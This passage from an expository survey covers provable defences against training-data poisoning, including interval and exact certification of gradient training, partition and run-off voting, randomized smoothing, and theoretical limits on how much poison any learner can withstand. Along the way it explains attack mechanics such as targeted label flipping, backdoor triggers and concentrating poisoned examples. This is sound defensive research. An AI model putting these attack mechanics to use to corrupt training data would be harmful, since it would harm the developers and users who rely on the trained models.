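lower end = 3.875 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 4.1875;

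upper end = 4.125 + 0.5 × 1.375 = 4.8125.

Without poisoning, θ would now be 4.5, so this proves that the attacker has moved it by at most 0.3125.

The same arithmetic applies to each layer of a neural network. If a weight lies between 1 and 2 and the signal it multiplies lies between −1 and 3, their product lies between −2 and 6. Calculating these intervals forwards through the network gives limits on its outputs, and then working backwards gives limits on the gradients.

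If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, a single example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so no finite interval would be possible. The learner then has to clip gradients, limiting the size of each component to some maximum κ. With κ = 0.05 and batches of 10,000, 100 arbitrary examples contribute at most 100 × 0.05/10,000 = 0.0005 to each component of the average gradient. The resulting certificate applies only to training with clipping.

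### Why the intervals become too wide

In the example, an attacker can get θ to 4.6875 after two steps by raising a reading by 1, or to 4.3125 by lowering it by 1. The true range is therefore 0.375 wide, but the calculated interval is 0.625 wide. The interval is wider because the calculation combines a low θ with a gradient that is only possible when θ is high.

This error grows with every step. If training continues on the same four readings, the real range never becomes wider than 0.5, because each step pulls θ towards the average reading. But the calculated interval is over 28 wide after ten steps.

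Bounding each parameter separately adds another source of error when a model has several. Suppose one label flip can raise the first parameter from 0 to 1 and a different flip can do the same to the second, but the attacker may flip only one label. The intervals for the two parameters include both equaling 1, which no attack can produce. If the score for some input is 1.5 minus the sum of the parameters, the real score never falls below 0.5, but the intervals allow a score of −0.5, so they cannot rule out a changed prediction.

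The method also assumes that the attacker can poison the maximum number of examples in every batch. A certificate for 100 poisoned examples per batch covers 100 in the whole dataset, even if they all land in one batch, but it allows for far more damage than 100 examples in total could cause.

For these reasons, Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get a meaningful limit. A larger batch dilutes a fixed number of poisoned examples, and fewer passes leave less time for the intervals to grow. Larger and deeper networks gave weaker guarantees, as did tasks with more than two classes.

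### Interval proofs on larger datasets

Despite these problems, the interval method takes little enough computation to use on datasets of realistic size. The table shows the four main tasks in the 2024 experiments.

| Task | Examples in the dataset | Trained part of the model | Seconds per step with intervals | Seconds per step without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | Whole network, typically one hidden layer of 50 units | 0.25 | 0.12 |
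| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | Classifier on 32 features derived from the pixels | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | Final part of a small image network | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Steering a car from camera images | 31,573 | Final layers of a driving network | 53 | 42 |

Training was short. The electricity model went through its data once, in roughly 200 steps. The digit classifier trained for three steps, each using all 60,000 images. For the retinal and driving tasks, the earlier layers had already been trained on data that Sosnin and colleagues assumed to be clean.

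In the retinal task, the network first learned to tell healthy eyes from two diseases. Sosnin and colleagues then trained it further on a third disease, whose scans an attacker might have mislabelled. Each batch of 6,000 scans contained 3,000 of the third disease. The further training was guaranteed to improve on the original network's accuracy as long as the attacker could mislabel fewer than about 600 of those 3,000 scans, or 20%.

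They also mislabelled random scans of the third disease. Accuracy fell significantly but stayed above the proved limit. Random mislabelling is a weak attack, so this test does not show how much of the gap between the measured accuracy and the proved limit is due to loose intervals.

On the digits, Levine and Feizi's vote among many models gave stronger guarantees than the intervals for every number of flipped labels compared. Training its 3,000 models took about 20 hours, while the interval calculation took a few seconds. The intervals also have the advantage of describing an ordinary training procedure rather than a vote among models, which is a different learner.

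### Sound and complete methods

*Abstract Gradient Training*, in which Sosnin and colleagues extended the interval method, uses two standard terms for the quality of a proof method. A method is sound if it confirms only true claims, and complete if it confirms every true claim.

Replacing one of the seven instrument readings with a value from 0 to 10 moves their mean by at most 6/7, so it is true that the mean moves by at most 1. The cruder argument from the beginning cannot confirm this, because it only gives a limit of 10/7. Both that argument and the interval method are sound but incomplete.

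Testing has the opposite weakness. A tester who calls a learner resilient whenever all their attacks fail will confirm every resilient learner, so the procedure is complete. But it is unsound, because it also confirms learners whose weaknesses the attacks missed.

### How loose are the intervals?

*Abstract Gradient Training* measures how loose the proved limit is, using a problem small enough to check completely. The training set had 128 points in two interlocking crescents, and the model had ten parameters and trained for 14 steps. The attacker could flip one label, which allowed only 128 possible attacks, so Sosnin and colleagues could train a model for each.

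They compared the intervals with several versions of mixed-integer programming, a method for finding the best solution when some variables must be whole numbers. Each example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker flips its label and 0 if not. Equations describe how the labels determine the gradients, and how the gradients determine the parameters. A solver then finds the highest and lowest possible values of each parameter. The widths in the table are totals over all ten parameters.

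| Method | Total width of the intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Simplified (linear) equations, all 14 steps together | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact equations, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Exact equations, five steps at a time | 52.2 | about 15 hours |
| Exact equations, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The interval method's total was about 22 times the exact total. The last row's answer was exact, because some flip among the 128 trained models reached each end of every interval.

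Most of the improvement came from treating the steps together. Exact equations for single steps still gave a width of 198.5, because each step began from a set of separate intervals, which don't show which parameter values can occur together. Treating all 14 steps at once was faster than treating five at a time.

Even with exact intervals for each parameter, a small number of safe predictions remained uncertified, because the intervals include combinations of parameter values that no single attack can produce.

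### Proving the exact worst case

*Exact Certification* removes this last source of error by including the final test in the same problem. Sosnin and colleagues describe the method as the first sound and complete one for models trained by gradient descent.

The solver avoids trying every attack by ruling out whole groups at once. Suppose it has found an attack that causes six test errors. It divides the other attacks into those that flip label 17 and those that do not. For each group, it solves an easier problem in which the attacker may also flip fractions of labels, such as 0.3 of one and 0.7 of another. Fractions only give the attacker more options, so the answer is an upper limit on the errors that any attack in the group can cause. If the limit for the second group is 5.8, no attack in it can cause more than five errors, and the solver can skip the group. It divides any group it cannot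 rule out and repeats the process.

Finding strong attacks and proving limits needed different improvements. On a dataset of iris flowers with 80 training examples, tighter equations made the proved limit fall faster but hardly helped to find better attacks. To find those, Sosnin and colleagues added a search that repeatedly swaps a few poisoned labels for clean ones and retrains the model. The search quickly found strong attacks, which let the solver discard more groups.

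A third dataset contained 320 medical records for predicting the progression of diabetes. The attacker could change 50 of the target values by up to 0.5 and wanted to keep the loss high throughout training. In the worst attack, the loss rose and fell repeatedly instead of settling.

All these models had a single linear layer, and the largest dataset had 320 training examples. Exact answers are inherently hard to scale. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who change training labels to alter the prediction for one chosen input. They proved that finding a dataset's exact robustness to such attacks is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which means researchers believe no method can be fast in every case. They calculated lower and upper bounds instead.

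When the solver runs out of time, the limit it has reached is sound but incomplete, like that of the interval method. Sosnin and colleagues show that this limit is never weaker than the interval limit the solver starts from.

### Fixed random choices

The interval and exact certificates apply to one training run, with fixed starting parameters, data order and settings. A company that retrains with another random seed needs a new calculation, because the same poison can do more harm when the data come in a different order.

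The limit from Steinhardt and colleagues does not depend on the random seed, because when the loss is convex, every training run that reaches the minimum ends with the same training loss, regardless of where it starts or the order in which it sees the data.

The fixed order also means that each poisoned example must replace a clean one. If an attacker instead inserts an email at the start of a list, every later email moves down by one, and the last email in each batch moves into the next batch. The clean and poisoned runs then differ in every batch, even though the attacker added only one example.

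Developers often choose settings such as the learning rate by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on part of the received data. Poison in that part could change their choice, and a certificate calculated for fixed settings does not cover this.

One can relax these assumptions. For example, to allow any order, one can use the most extreme gradients in the whole dataset at every step instead of those in the current batch, but this makes the intervals even wider.

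## How can one prove that a single prediction will not change?

Interval and exact proofs analyse an existing training procedure. It can be easier to change the learner so that each poisoned example affects only a small part of it. The proof then consists mostly of counting, and it also works for deep neural networks. Each input gets its own certificate, which gives a number of changes to the training set that cannot alter its prediction.

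### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi split the training set into non-overlapping parts and train a separate model on each. Every model then labels the new input, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

Suppose there are 50 parts, and 31 models label an email "spam" while 19 label it "legitimate". Adding an example to the training set changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The same is true of removing an example. If an attacker turns five votes, "spam" still wins by 26 to 24. A sixth makes it 25 to 25. The vote therefore certifies five additions or removals, or six if "spam" wins ties. In general,

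certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not.

A replacement counts as two changes here too, because the old and new examples may be in different parts. The 31-to-19 vote therefore certifies the prediction against only two replacements if "spam" loses ties.

Which part an example goes to must depend only on that example. If the learner assigned emails to the parts in rotation, one extra email at the start could change all 50 models by shifting every later email to a different part. Levine and Feizi use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and take the remainder, so with 50 parts an image with a pixel sum of 12,345 goes to part 45. An attacker who knows the rule can choose which part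 each poisoned image goes to. This does not weaken the certificate, which already allows for every poisoned example changing a vote.

The same count applies to backdoors. An email containing a trigger is an input like any other, and its certificate guarantees that training on clean data would have given it the same label. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

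*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to linked data, such as a social network, where one false account might affect several parts. If each poisoned item can affect at most two parts, and the result of the vote would stay the same even with any five parts corrupted, the prediction is certified against two poisoned items.

### What the vote costs in accuracy

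With 50 parts, no certificate can exceed 25 changes. More parts raise this limit but leave each model less data to train on. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on three standard image datasets: handwritten digits (60,000 training images), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and German traffic signs (39,209 images in 43 classes). The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

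| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote without poisoning | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
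| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

When the digits are split into 3,000 parts, each model trains on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the vote is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, ordinary networks trained on all 50,000 photographs exceed 90% accuracy, but splitting the photographs into even 50 parts lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points. For half the test images, the prediction is then guaranteed to stay the same after up to nine changes to the training set, or 0.018% of its size.

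The table counts only correct predictions, but a wrong one can be just as stable. If 40 of 50 models label a frog "bird", that answer has a certificate of at least 14 changes.

A big lead also does not show that the attacker stayed within the certified number of changes. An attacker who gets 500 poisoned examples into the training set can put ten in each of 50 parts. All 50 models may then output the attacker's label, and this unanimous vote certifies that label against at least 24 changes. The certificate only guarantees that the label would stay the same if someone removed 24 of the 500 poisoned examples.

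### When only the labels are in doubt

Splitting the data reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change labels but not images. Every model can then learn general features from all the unlabelled images, and the learner has to split up only the labels. It assigns images to parts without using their labels, so a relabelled image stays in its part and one flip changes at most one vote. The 31-to-19 vote is therefore certified against five flips, but against only two arbitrary replacements.

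With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version classified 89.0% of test images correctly without poisoning, compared with 44.5% for the general version. Half the test images had a guarantee against 392 flipped labels. For telling ones from sevens, a specialised form reached 95.5% accuracy, and flipping up to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels could not change any correct prediction. These guarantees no longer apply if an attacker inserts even one image.

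Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues had earlier protected against label flips by adding noise (*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, 2020). For a task with two labels, their learner flips each training label with probability q before training. It predicts the label that results most often over all possible random flips.

Suppose q is 40%. An email labelled "spam" in the training set keeps that label in 60% of the noisy copies. If an attacker flips it to "legitimate", it still appears as "spam" in 40% of them. The attacker has changed how often each label appears, but both labels still occur. If a prediction results from a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above 1/2, then r flips cannot change it as long as

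r ≤ ln(1/[4p(1 − p)]) / [2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)].

For p = 99% and q = 40%, this certifies 19 flips. With q = 10% it certifies none, because each of the attacker's flips matters more. But stronger noise also makes the labels less informative, which tends to pull p towards 50%. At p = 60%, even q = 40% certifies no flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a slower calculation that certifies about twice as many flips.

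Applying the method directly would require training a separate model on each of many noisy copies of the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using a linear model on fixed features. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that do not depend on the labels, so they can calculate a lower limit on p without sampling.

In telling dogs from fish, 23 flips or fewer were enough to change over 99% of an undefended network's test predictions. The defended network classified 81.3% of the test images correctly with a guarantee against 23 flips. When no data were poisoned, the defence lowered accuracy on the ones and sevens from 99.1% to 94.5%. On CIFAR-10, half the test images had a guarantee against 175 flips, while Levine and Feizi's vote protected half of them against more than twice as many.

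### Training on random subsamples

Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on k examples drawn at random from the n in the training set, instead of on a fixed part of the data. The same example may be drawn more than once. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) derive certificates for bagging in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*.

As with Gao and colleagues' single random draw, an attack has no effect on a model whose examples are all clean. If an attacker has replaced r of the n examples, this happens with probability (1 − r/n)^k. The attack can therefore lower the winning label's share of the vote by at most 1 − (1 − r/n)^k, and raise the runner-up's share by at most the same amount. Leaving aside a tiny rounding term, the winner stays ahead if

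p₁ − p₂ > 2[1 − (1 − r/n)^k],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two labels' shares of the vote on clean data. For 60,000 digits, draws of 100 and 100 replacements, the right-hand side is about 0.31. A 70-to-30 vote is safe and a 60-to-40 vote is not.

The shares refer to all possible draws, which are far too many to train on, so Jia and colleagues estimated them cautiously from 1,000 trained models. The chance that any of their 10,000 test images received a false certificate was at most 0.1%. With these settings, certified accuracy on the digits was 91.1% for 100 changes, where a replacement counts as one change. Partition voting with 1,200 parts reached 92.1% for 100 additions or removals, which amounts to only 50 replacements because each replacement is one removal and one addition.

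On CIFAR-10, partition voting seems to do better. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) compare its certified accuracies of 46% for ten changes and 34% for 20 with less than 40% and 25% for random subsampling. This comparison is also inexact because the two methods count changes differently. They also note that when an online service uses random subsampling, every new input brings another chance of a false certificate, so the total risk grows for as long as the service runs. Partition voting has no such risk because it involves no estimates.

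### Getting more from the same vote

In partition voting with 50 models, the most harmful poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. This cuts the lead by 2/50, or 4% of the votes. Wang, Levine and Feizi reduce this drop with "finite aggregation", which trains several models on each example. For example, they split the data into 800 pieces and train 800 models on 16 pieces each, so that every piece goes to 16 models.

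Each model still trains on 1/50 of the data on average, and each poisoned example still reaches 1/50 of the models. But the 16 models it reaches seldom all vote for the winner. If ten of them do and the other six already vote for the runner-up, the attacker can gain only from changing the ten, so the lead falls by at most 20/800, or 2.5% of the votes. The certificate assumes that the attacker picks the pieces that reduce the lead the most.

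In *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023), the two labels with the most votes go into a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Models that first voted for neither label can therefore help decide between them.

Suppose 20 of 50 models label a photograph "cat", 17 label it "dog" and 13 label it "bird". Under a simple majority vote, switching two models from "cat" to "dog" makes "dog" win by 19 to 18, so the vote certifies the prediction against only one change. Now suppose ten of the 13 "bird" models score "cat" above "dog". "Cat" then wins the second round against "dog" by 30 to 20, and an attacker needs five changes to force a tie.

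An attacker can succeed with fewer changes, however, by moving four votes from "cat" to "bird" in the first round. This leaves 16 votes for "cat" and 17 for each of the others, which eliminates "cat". The attacker could also try to get "bird" into the second round in place of "dog". If "cat" would beat "bird" by a wide margin there, the smallest successful attack needs four changes, so the run-off certifies the prediction against up to three.

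The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the data divided by 50.

| Method | Networks trained | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite aggregation with a run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| 32 networks per part with a run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

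In the last method, each part has 32 networks with different random seeds, and the learner averages their scores before the vote. Most of the improvement comes from this averaging, since the run-off added at most 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

A run-off requires no extra training. With the data divided into 250 pieces, training the models for partition voting with a run-off took about three hours on one graphics card, compared with 47 hours for finite aggregation with 16 models per piece. The run-off slightly lowers accuracy when the data isn't poisoned, because it counts run-off votes from models that have already picked a wrong label.

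### One attack against many inputs

Like targeted-poisoning risk, certified accuracy allows a different attack for each test input, so it can underestimate how well a vote withstands a single attack aimed at the whole test set.

Suppose a task has two labels and three models vote on three test inputs. Models 1 and 2 are right about input A, models 2 and 3 about input B, and models 1 and 3 about input C. For each input, an attacker who controls one of the two correct models can make the vote wrong, so none of the three predictions has a certificate. But each model is right about only two inputs, so an attacker who controls one model can make at most two of the three predictions wrong.

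A collective certificate gives an upper limit on how many predictions an attacker can change at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate this limit by mixed-integer programming. Because the exact calculation can become impractical for a large test set, they divide the test inputs into small groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the results. The total is a valid but looser limit, because it allows a different attack on each group. With groups of one, the method is the same as certifying each prediction separately.

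The difference can be small in practice. Wang and colleagues compared the two measures on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, allowing a single addition or removal. Certified accuracy was 67.9%, while at least 68.8% of test predictions stayed correct under any one attack. On the digits, the two measures were equal.

Chen and colleagues also found that, in ordinary bagging, some examples may by chance appear in many subsamples, and an attacker can control the vote by changing a few of those examples. Their "hash bagging" instead chooses subsamples with hash functions, which limits how many models any one example can affect.

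### A limit from differential privacy

Differentially private training adds noise so that, when δ = 0, changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this to derive a limit on the damage from poisoning.

For a loss that is never negative, draw a curve showing the probability that the loss exceeds each value a. The area under this curve is the expected loss. One change to the dataset raises the curve at each point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the area also grows by at most that factor. Making k changes one after another gives

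expected loss after k changes ≤ e^(kε) × expected loss on the clean dataset.

With ε = 0.1 and a clean error of 3%, ten changes can raise the expected error to at most 3% × e, or 8.2%. With 36 or more changes, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the damage.

The loss can also be the error on a single input. If training on clean data mislabels a particular email in 1% of runs, ten changes can raise that rate to at most 2.7%. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate from voting because it limits the probability of a wrong label over the random noise in training and does not guarantee what one particular model will predict. But it requires no calculation for each input.

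If δ is above 0, the limit is slightly higher. In the ten-change example, δ = 0.00001 adds less than 0.02 percentage points. Jia and colleagues tested differential privacy with this δ and ε = 0.3 on the ones and sevens. For 50 poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was 0%, compared with 97% for random subsampling.

The damage from real attacks may be far below the limit. Ma and colleagues attacked private versions of two simple statistical models by gradually adjusting the poisoned examples. The attacks did more harm when they could change more examples or when ε was larger, but the damage stayed below the limit. Either the attacks were too weak or the limit is loose for these learners, since it accounts only for their privacy and not for how they learn.

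### Why voting certificates are pessimistic

The proofs for partition voting and random subsampling assume that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of any model trained on it. Most models are not that fragile, but a proof that covers every possible training method must allow for methods that produce fragile ones. For example, a training method might produce a model that labels every email "legitimate" if the training data contain a certain phrase. An attacker could then control the model by adding one email with that phrase.

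Jia and colleagues proved that, except for rounding, their certificates cannot be improved without further assumptions. For any number of changes above the certified number, some training method gives the same votes on clean data, but an attack on it can change the result or force a tie.

Better certificates therefore require analyzing the individual models. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote. In the 31-to-19 example, if "spam" loses ties, an attacker must change six "spam" votes to change the prediction. If each of the 31 "spam" models takes ten flips to change, the attacker needs 60 flips, so the prediction is certified against 59. If six of those models take only two flips each, the attacker needs 12, so the prediction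 is certified against 11. The usual proof certifies it against five in both cases.

Calculating the number of flips for one model is usually hard, as Gupta and colleagues proved for linear classifiers. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising large parameters so strongly that each training example has a fixed weight, whatever the labels are. With two labels, the model's score is then a sum of contributions, one from each example, and flipping an example's label reverses the sign of its contribution.

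Suppose the contributions are 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, and a positive total means "spam". The total is 9. Flipping the label behind one of the 3s lowers the total by 6, to 3. No other single flip lowers it further, so the prediction withstands any one flip. Flipping the label behind the other 3 as well lowers the total to −3, which changes the prediction.

The table shows how many flips the new method certified for half of the correctly classified test images. The models were a version of kernel regression, which also allows this kind of calculation.

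| Dataset | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips (10 parts) | 173 flips (1,000 parts) |
| Digits | 356 flips (12 parts) | 82 flips (1,200 parts) |

Splitting the data into more parts weakened the guarantees here, because each model had less data and its predictions were easier to change. When the penalty on large parameters was weak, more parts strengthened the guarantees. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, such a model still had some provably correct predictions after 1,000 label flips, whereas Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,000 models had none beyond 500.

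These results cover only label flips, and the calculations are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, which real networks approach as their layers get wider. For real networks, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the interval method from Sosnin and colleagues to find how many flips each model withstands. Using this method also improved on the usual certificates when the number of parts was small or moderate.

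Voting may leave little room for improvement against attackers who can make arbitrary changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any learner can withstand, based on how much clean data the task requires. If the conjecture is true, partition voting and finite aggregation come within a constant factor of that limit, provided that the individual models need as few examples as possible to learn the task.

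## How much poisoning can any learner withstand?

Voting certificates apply to particular learners, so a better learner might withstand more poison. Other results prove limits on what any learner can achieve. Most of these results concern the targeted-poisoning risk, which is the share of test inputs that an attacker can get misclassified by preparing a separate attack for each.

### Budgets that grow more slowly than the dataset

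Gao and colleagues proved that any class of rules learnable from clean data is also learnable under targeted poisoning, with certificates, if the attacker's share of the dataset shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. They assume that some rule in the class is always right.

Their learner is a partition vote. If the attacker can replace b of m examples, the learner uses √(bm) parts of √(m/b) examples each. With 100 poisoned examples in a million, that makes 10,000 parts of 100 examples. If each poisoned example goes into the same part as the one it replaces, the attacker reaches at most 100 parts, or 1%. With 100 poisoned examples in 100 million, there are 100,000 parts of 1,000 examples, and the attacker reaches at most 0.1%. More data therefore makes each model more accurate and reduces the share of models that the attacker can spoil.

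Neither improves with more data if the attacker always controls 1% of it. The formula then gives parts of ten examples each, and the attacker can poison 10% of the parts.

### A fixed share of the dataset

For some tasks, no choice of parts would help. Gao and colleagues give an example with half-spaces in three dimensions. The inputs lie on two horizontal circles, one directly above the other, and the boundary must be a plane through the point midway between their centres. Points on the upper circle are positive and points on the lower one are negative, so a horizontal plane separates them perfectly.

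To make a learner misclassify one point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane now fits all the labels. The poisoned dataset looks exactly like clean data for which the tilted plane is the true rule, so a learner that is accurate under that rule gives the chosen point the wrong label. If each arc holds 1% of the data, the attack works on every learner that outputs half-spaces and would have an error below 1% if the tilted plane were the true rule.

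A learner that can output other rules might fit most of the arc but make an exception for the point at its centre. The attacker prevents this by shifting the arc at random, so the target could be anywhere in it.

The same attack works for every point on the circles. For any fixed poisoned share, however small, the targeted-poisoning risk therefore approaches 100% for every learner that keeps getting more accurate with more clean data. Giving up some of that accuracy can protect a learner.

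### The VC-dimension rate

How much accuracy a learner must lose to poisoning depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules it chooses from. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "spam if the email has more than t links" can give a single email either label, depending on t. But if one email has three links and another has eight, no such rule labels the first spam and the second legitimate. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1. For linear classifiers with 1,000 features, it is 1,001.

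In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved that the lowest risk a learner can achieve under targeted poisoning is proportional to ηd, where η is the share of examples the attacker may replace and d is the VC dimension. For this result, they too assume that some rule in the class is always right.

To show that a risk of this order is achievable, they again use a partition vote:

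1. The learner splits the data into parts of about 1/(7η) examples, so the attacker can reach only about a seventh of them, or at most a sixth after rounding.
2. A known learning method has an expected error of at most d/(s + 1) when it trains on s clean examples. On parts of this size, that is at most 7ηd.
3. If the models are wrong 7ηd of the time on average, a sixth or more of them can be wrong on at most 6 × 7ηd = 42ηd of the inputs.
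4. On every other input, fewer than a sixth of the models are wrong before the attack, and the attacker can spoil at most another sixth. The majority is still right.

With a poisoned share of 0.01% and a VC dimension of 10, the risk is at most 4.2%.

This is consistent with the two-circle example. The parts stay the same size no matter how much data arrives, so the models never become accurate enough to follow the attacker's tilted plane. Most parts contain no example from the flipped arcs.

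An email example shows why no learner can do much better. Suppose a training set has 100,000 emails and the attacker may replace 0.1% of them, or 100. Suppose also that there are 100 rare kinds of email, each making up 0.05% of all mail, and that knowing the correct label for one kind doesn't help predict the others. Each kind has about 50 copies in the training set, so an attacker who targets one kind can relabel all of them. The learner can then do no better than guess that kind's label, and it will be wrong about half the time. Since the rare kinds make up 5% of all mail, the targeted-poisoning risk is at least about 2.5%.

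An indiscriminate attacker has to use the same 100 changes against all test emails. Making the labels of one kind of email contradictory takes about 25 changes, so the attacker can spoil four kinds, or 0.2% of all mail. This is twice the poisoned share. Twice the poisoned share is also the general limit under nasty noise, and like the Kearns–Li limit, it does not depend on the VC dimension. Adding more rare kinds of email would raise the targeted-poisoning risk but not the 0.2%.

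Hanneke and colleagues' general lower limit is ηd/32, or 1% if that is smaller. This is up to 1,344 times lower than their upper limit of 42ηd, and they leave closing the gap as an open problem. For learners that must output a single half-space instead of a vote, their best guarantee is proportional to ηd³, where d is the number of dimensions. It is unknown whether the cube is necessary.

### When no rule is always right

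Noisy labels make targeted attacks much stronger. Suppose users mark a newsletter as spam half the time, and the training set has 10,000 copies of it. The number of "spam" labels will nearly always be within 200 of 5,000. Without poisoning, a learner that predicts the majority label is wrong half the time. An attacker who knows the next user's label and can change 200 training labels, or 2%, can nearly always make the majority differ from that label, and so make the learner wrong.

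Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every learner that makes no random choices, there is some data source on which an attacker can raise the learner's error to at least roughly twice that of the best rule.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* shows that learners can do better by making random choices. The lowest error they can achieve exceeds the best rule's error by on the order of √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors. With a VC dimension d of 1 and a poisoned share η of 1%, the excess is on the order of 10 percentage points, compared with 1 point when some rule is always right. A learner can achieve this by picking a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rises, so that a few changed labels shift the probabilities only slightly.

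The newsletter example also shows why a square root appears. Suppose the attacker can change 1% of the labels. A good learner should seldom answer "spam" when only 40% of users call the newsletter spam, and should nearly always answer "spam" when 60% do. Its probability of answering "spam" must rise from near 0 to near 1 over those 20 percentage points. If we divide the range into ten steps of two points each, the probability has to rise by about a tenth in at least one step. If that step is centred on 50%, the attacker can move the share of "spam" labels to whichever end makes a mistake more likely, which raises the error from 50% to about 55%.

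Publishing the random choices need not weaken the guarantee. The learner can draw one random number between 0 and 1 and answer "spam" if its calculated probability of "spam" is above that number. Even an attacker who sees the number can change the answer only by moving the probability from one side of the number to the other. The paper proves that for any learner whose guarantee relies on secret random choices, there is a different learner with an equally good guarantee when the choices are public.

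### The lethal dose conjecture

The VC dimension describes a whole class of rules, but some inputs are easier to learn than others. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* therefore proposes a limit for each input. Under this conjecture, if even the best learner needs n clean examples to get an input right with some fixed probability, then no learner trained on N examples can withstand more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones.

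The reasoning is that if N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples, just enough to learn from, will contain one poisoned example on average. In the earlier email example, a learner needs about 2,000 emails to have a good chance of seeing a kind that makes up 0.05% of mail. With N = 100,000, the conjecture gives a limit of about 50, which is the number of copies the attacker has to relabel.

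Hanneke and colleagues proved the same scaling for a whole class of rules. Learning from clean data with an error of e takes on the order of d/e examples. Under poisoning, a learner can achieve an error of e only if the poisoned share is at most on the order of e/d, the reciprocal of that number of examples.

The conjecture has been proved for two tasks without noise. In one, the learner must memorise a separate label for each input, as with the rare emails. In the other, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and must only match k groups to k names. Matching them takes on the order of k clean examples, and poisoning on the order of N/k examples defeats every learner that treats the names alike.

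They also give a more general argument. Suppose two data sources require different answers for the same input, and changing a fraction δ of the examples from one source is enough to make its data look like data from the other. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the sources apart. An attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing, on average, δN of the N training examples. If δ is 0.1%, the learner needs at least hundreds of clean examples, and the attacker can succeed by changing about 1,000 in a million.

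This argument would prove the conjecture only if 1/δ examples were also enough to learn the right answer. With noisy labels, they may not be. Suppose 51% of users call a certain newsletter spam. A learner needs about 4,100 labels to identify the more common answer with 90% probability. With a million labels, N/n is about 240, but an attacker has to flip about 10,000 labels to overturn the majority of about 510,000 to 490,000. The gap between these two numbers grows as the share of "spam" labels approaches 50%, so no single constant factor makes the conjecture hold for all noisy tasks. The paper's result for inputs in bell-shaped clusters has the same weakness, because it proves only a minimum for n.

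*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that the conjecture can also overestimate the damage from indiscriminate attacks. Different test inputs may require different poisoned examples, as with the 100 rare kinds of email, and an attacker may not be able to add all of them.

Even so, the conjecture suggested a useful experiment. If a model can learn the same task from fewer examples, a partition vote can use more parts without losing accuracy, which should strengthen its certificates. The experiment trained the individual models on automatically altered copies of the images. They needed only half as much data for similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. The number of poisoned examples that the vote could withstand at similar certified accuracy roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled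 on traffic signs.

### Repeated attacks on a model that keeps learning

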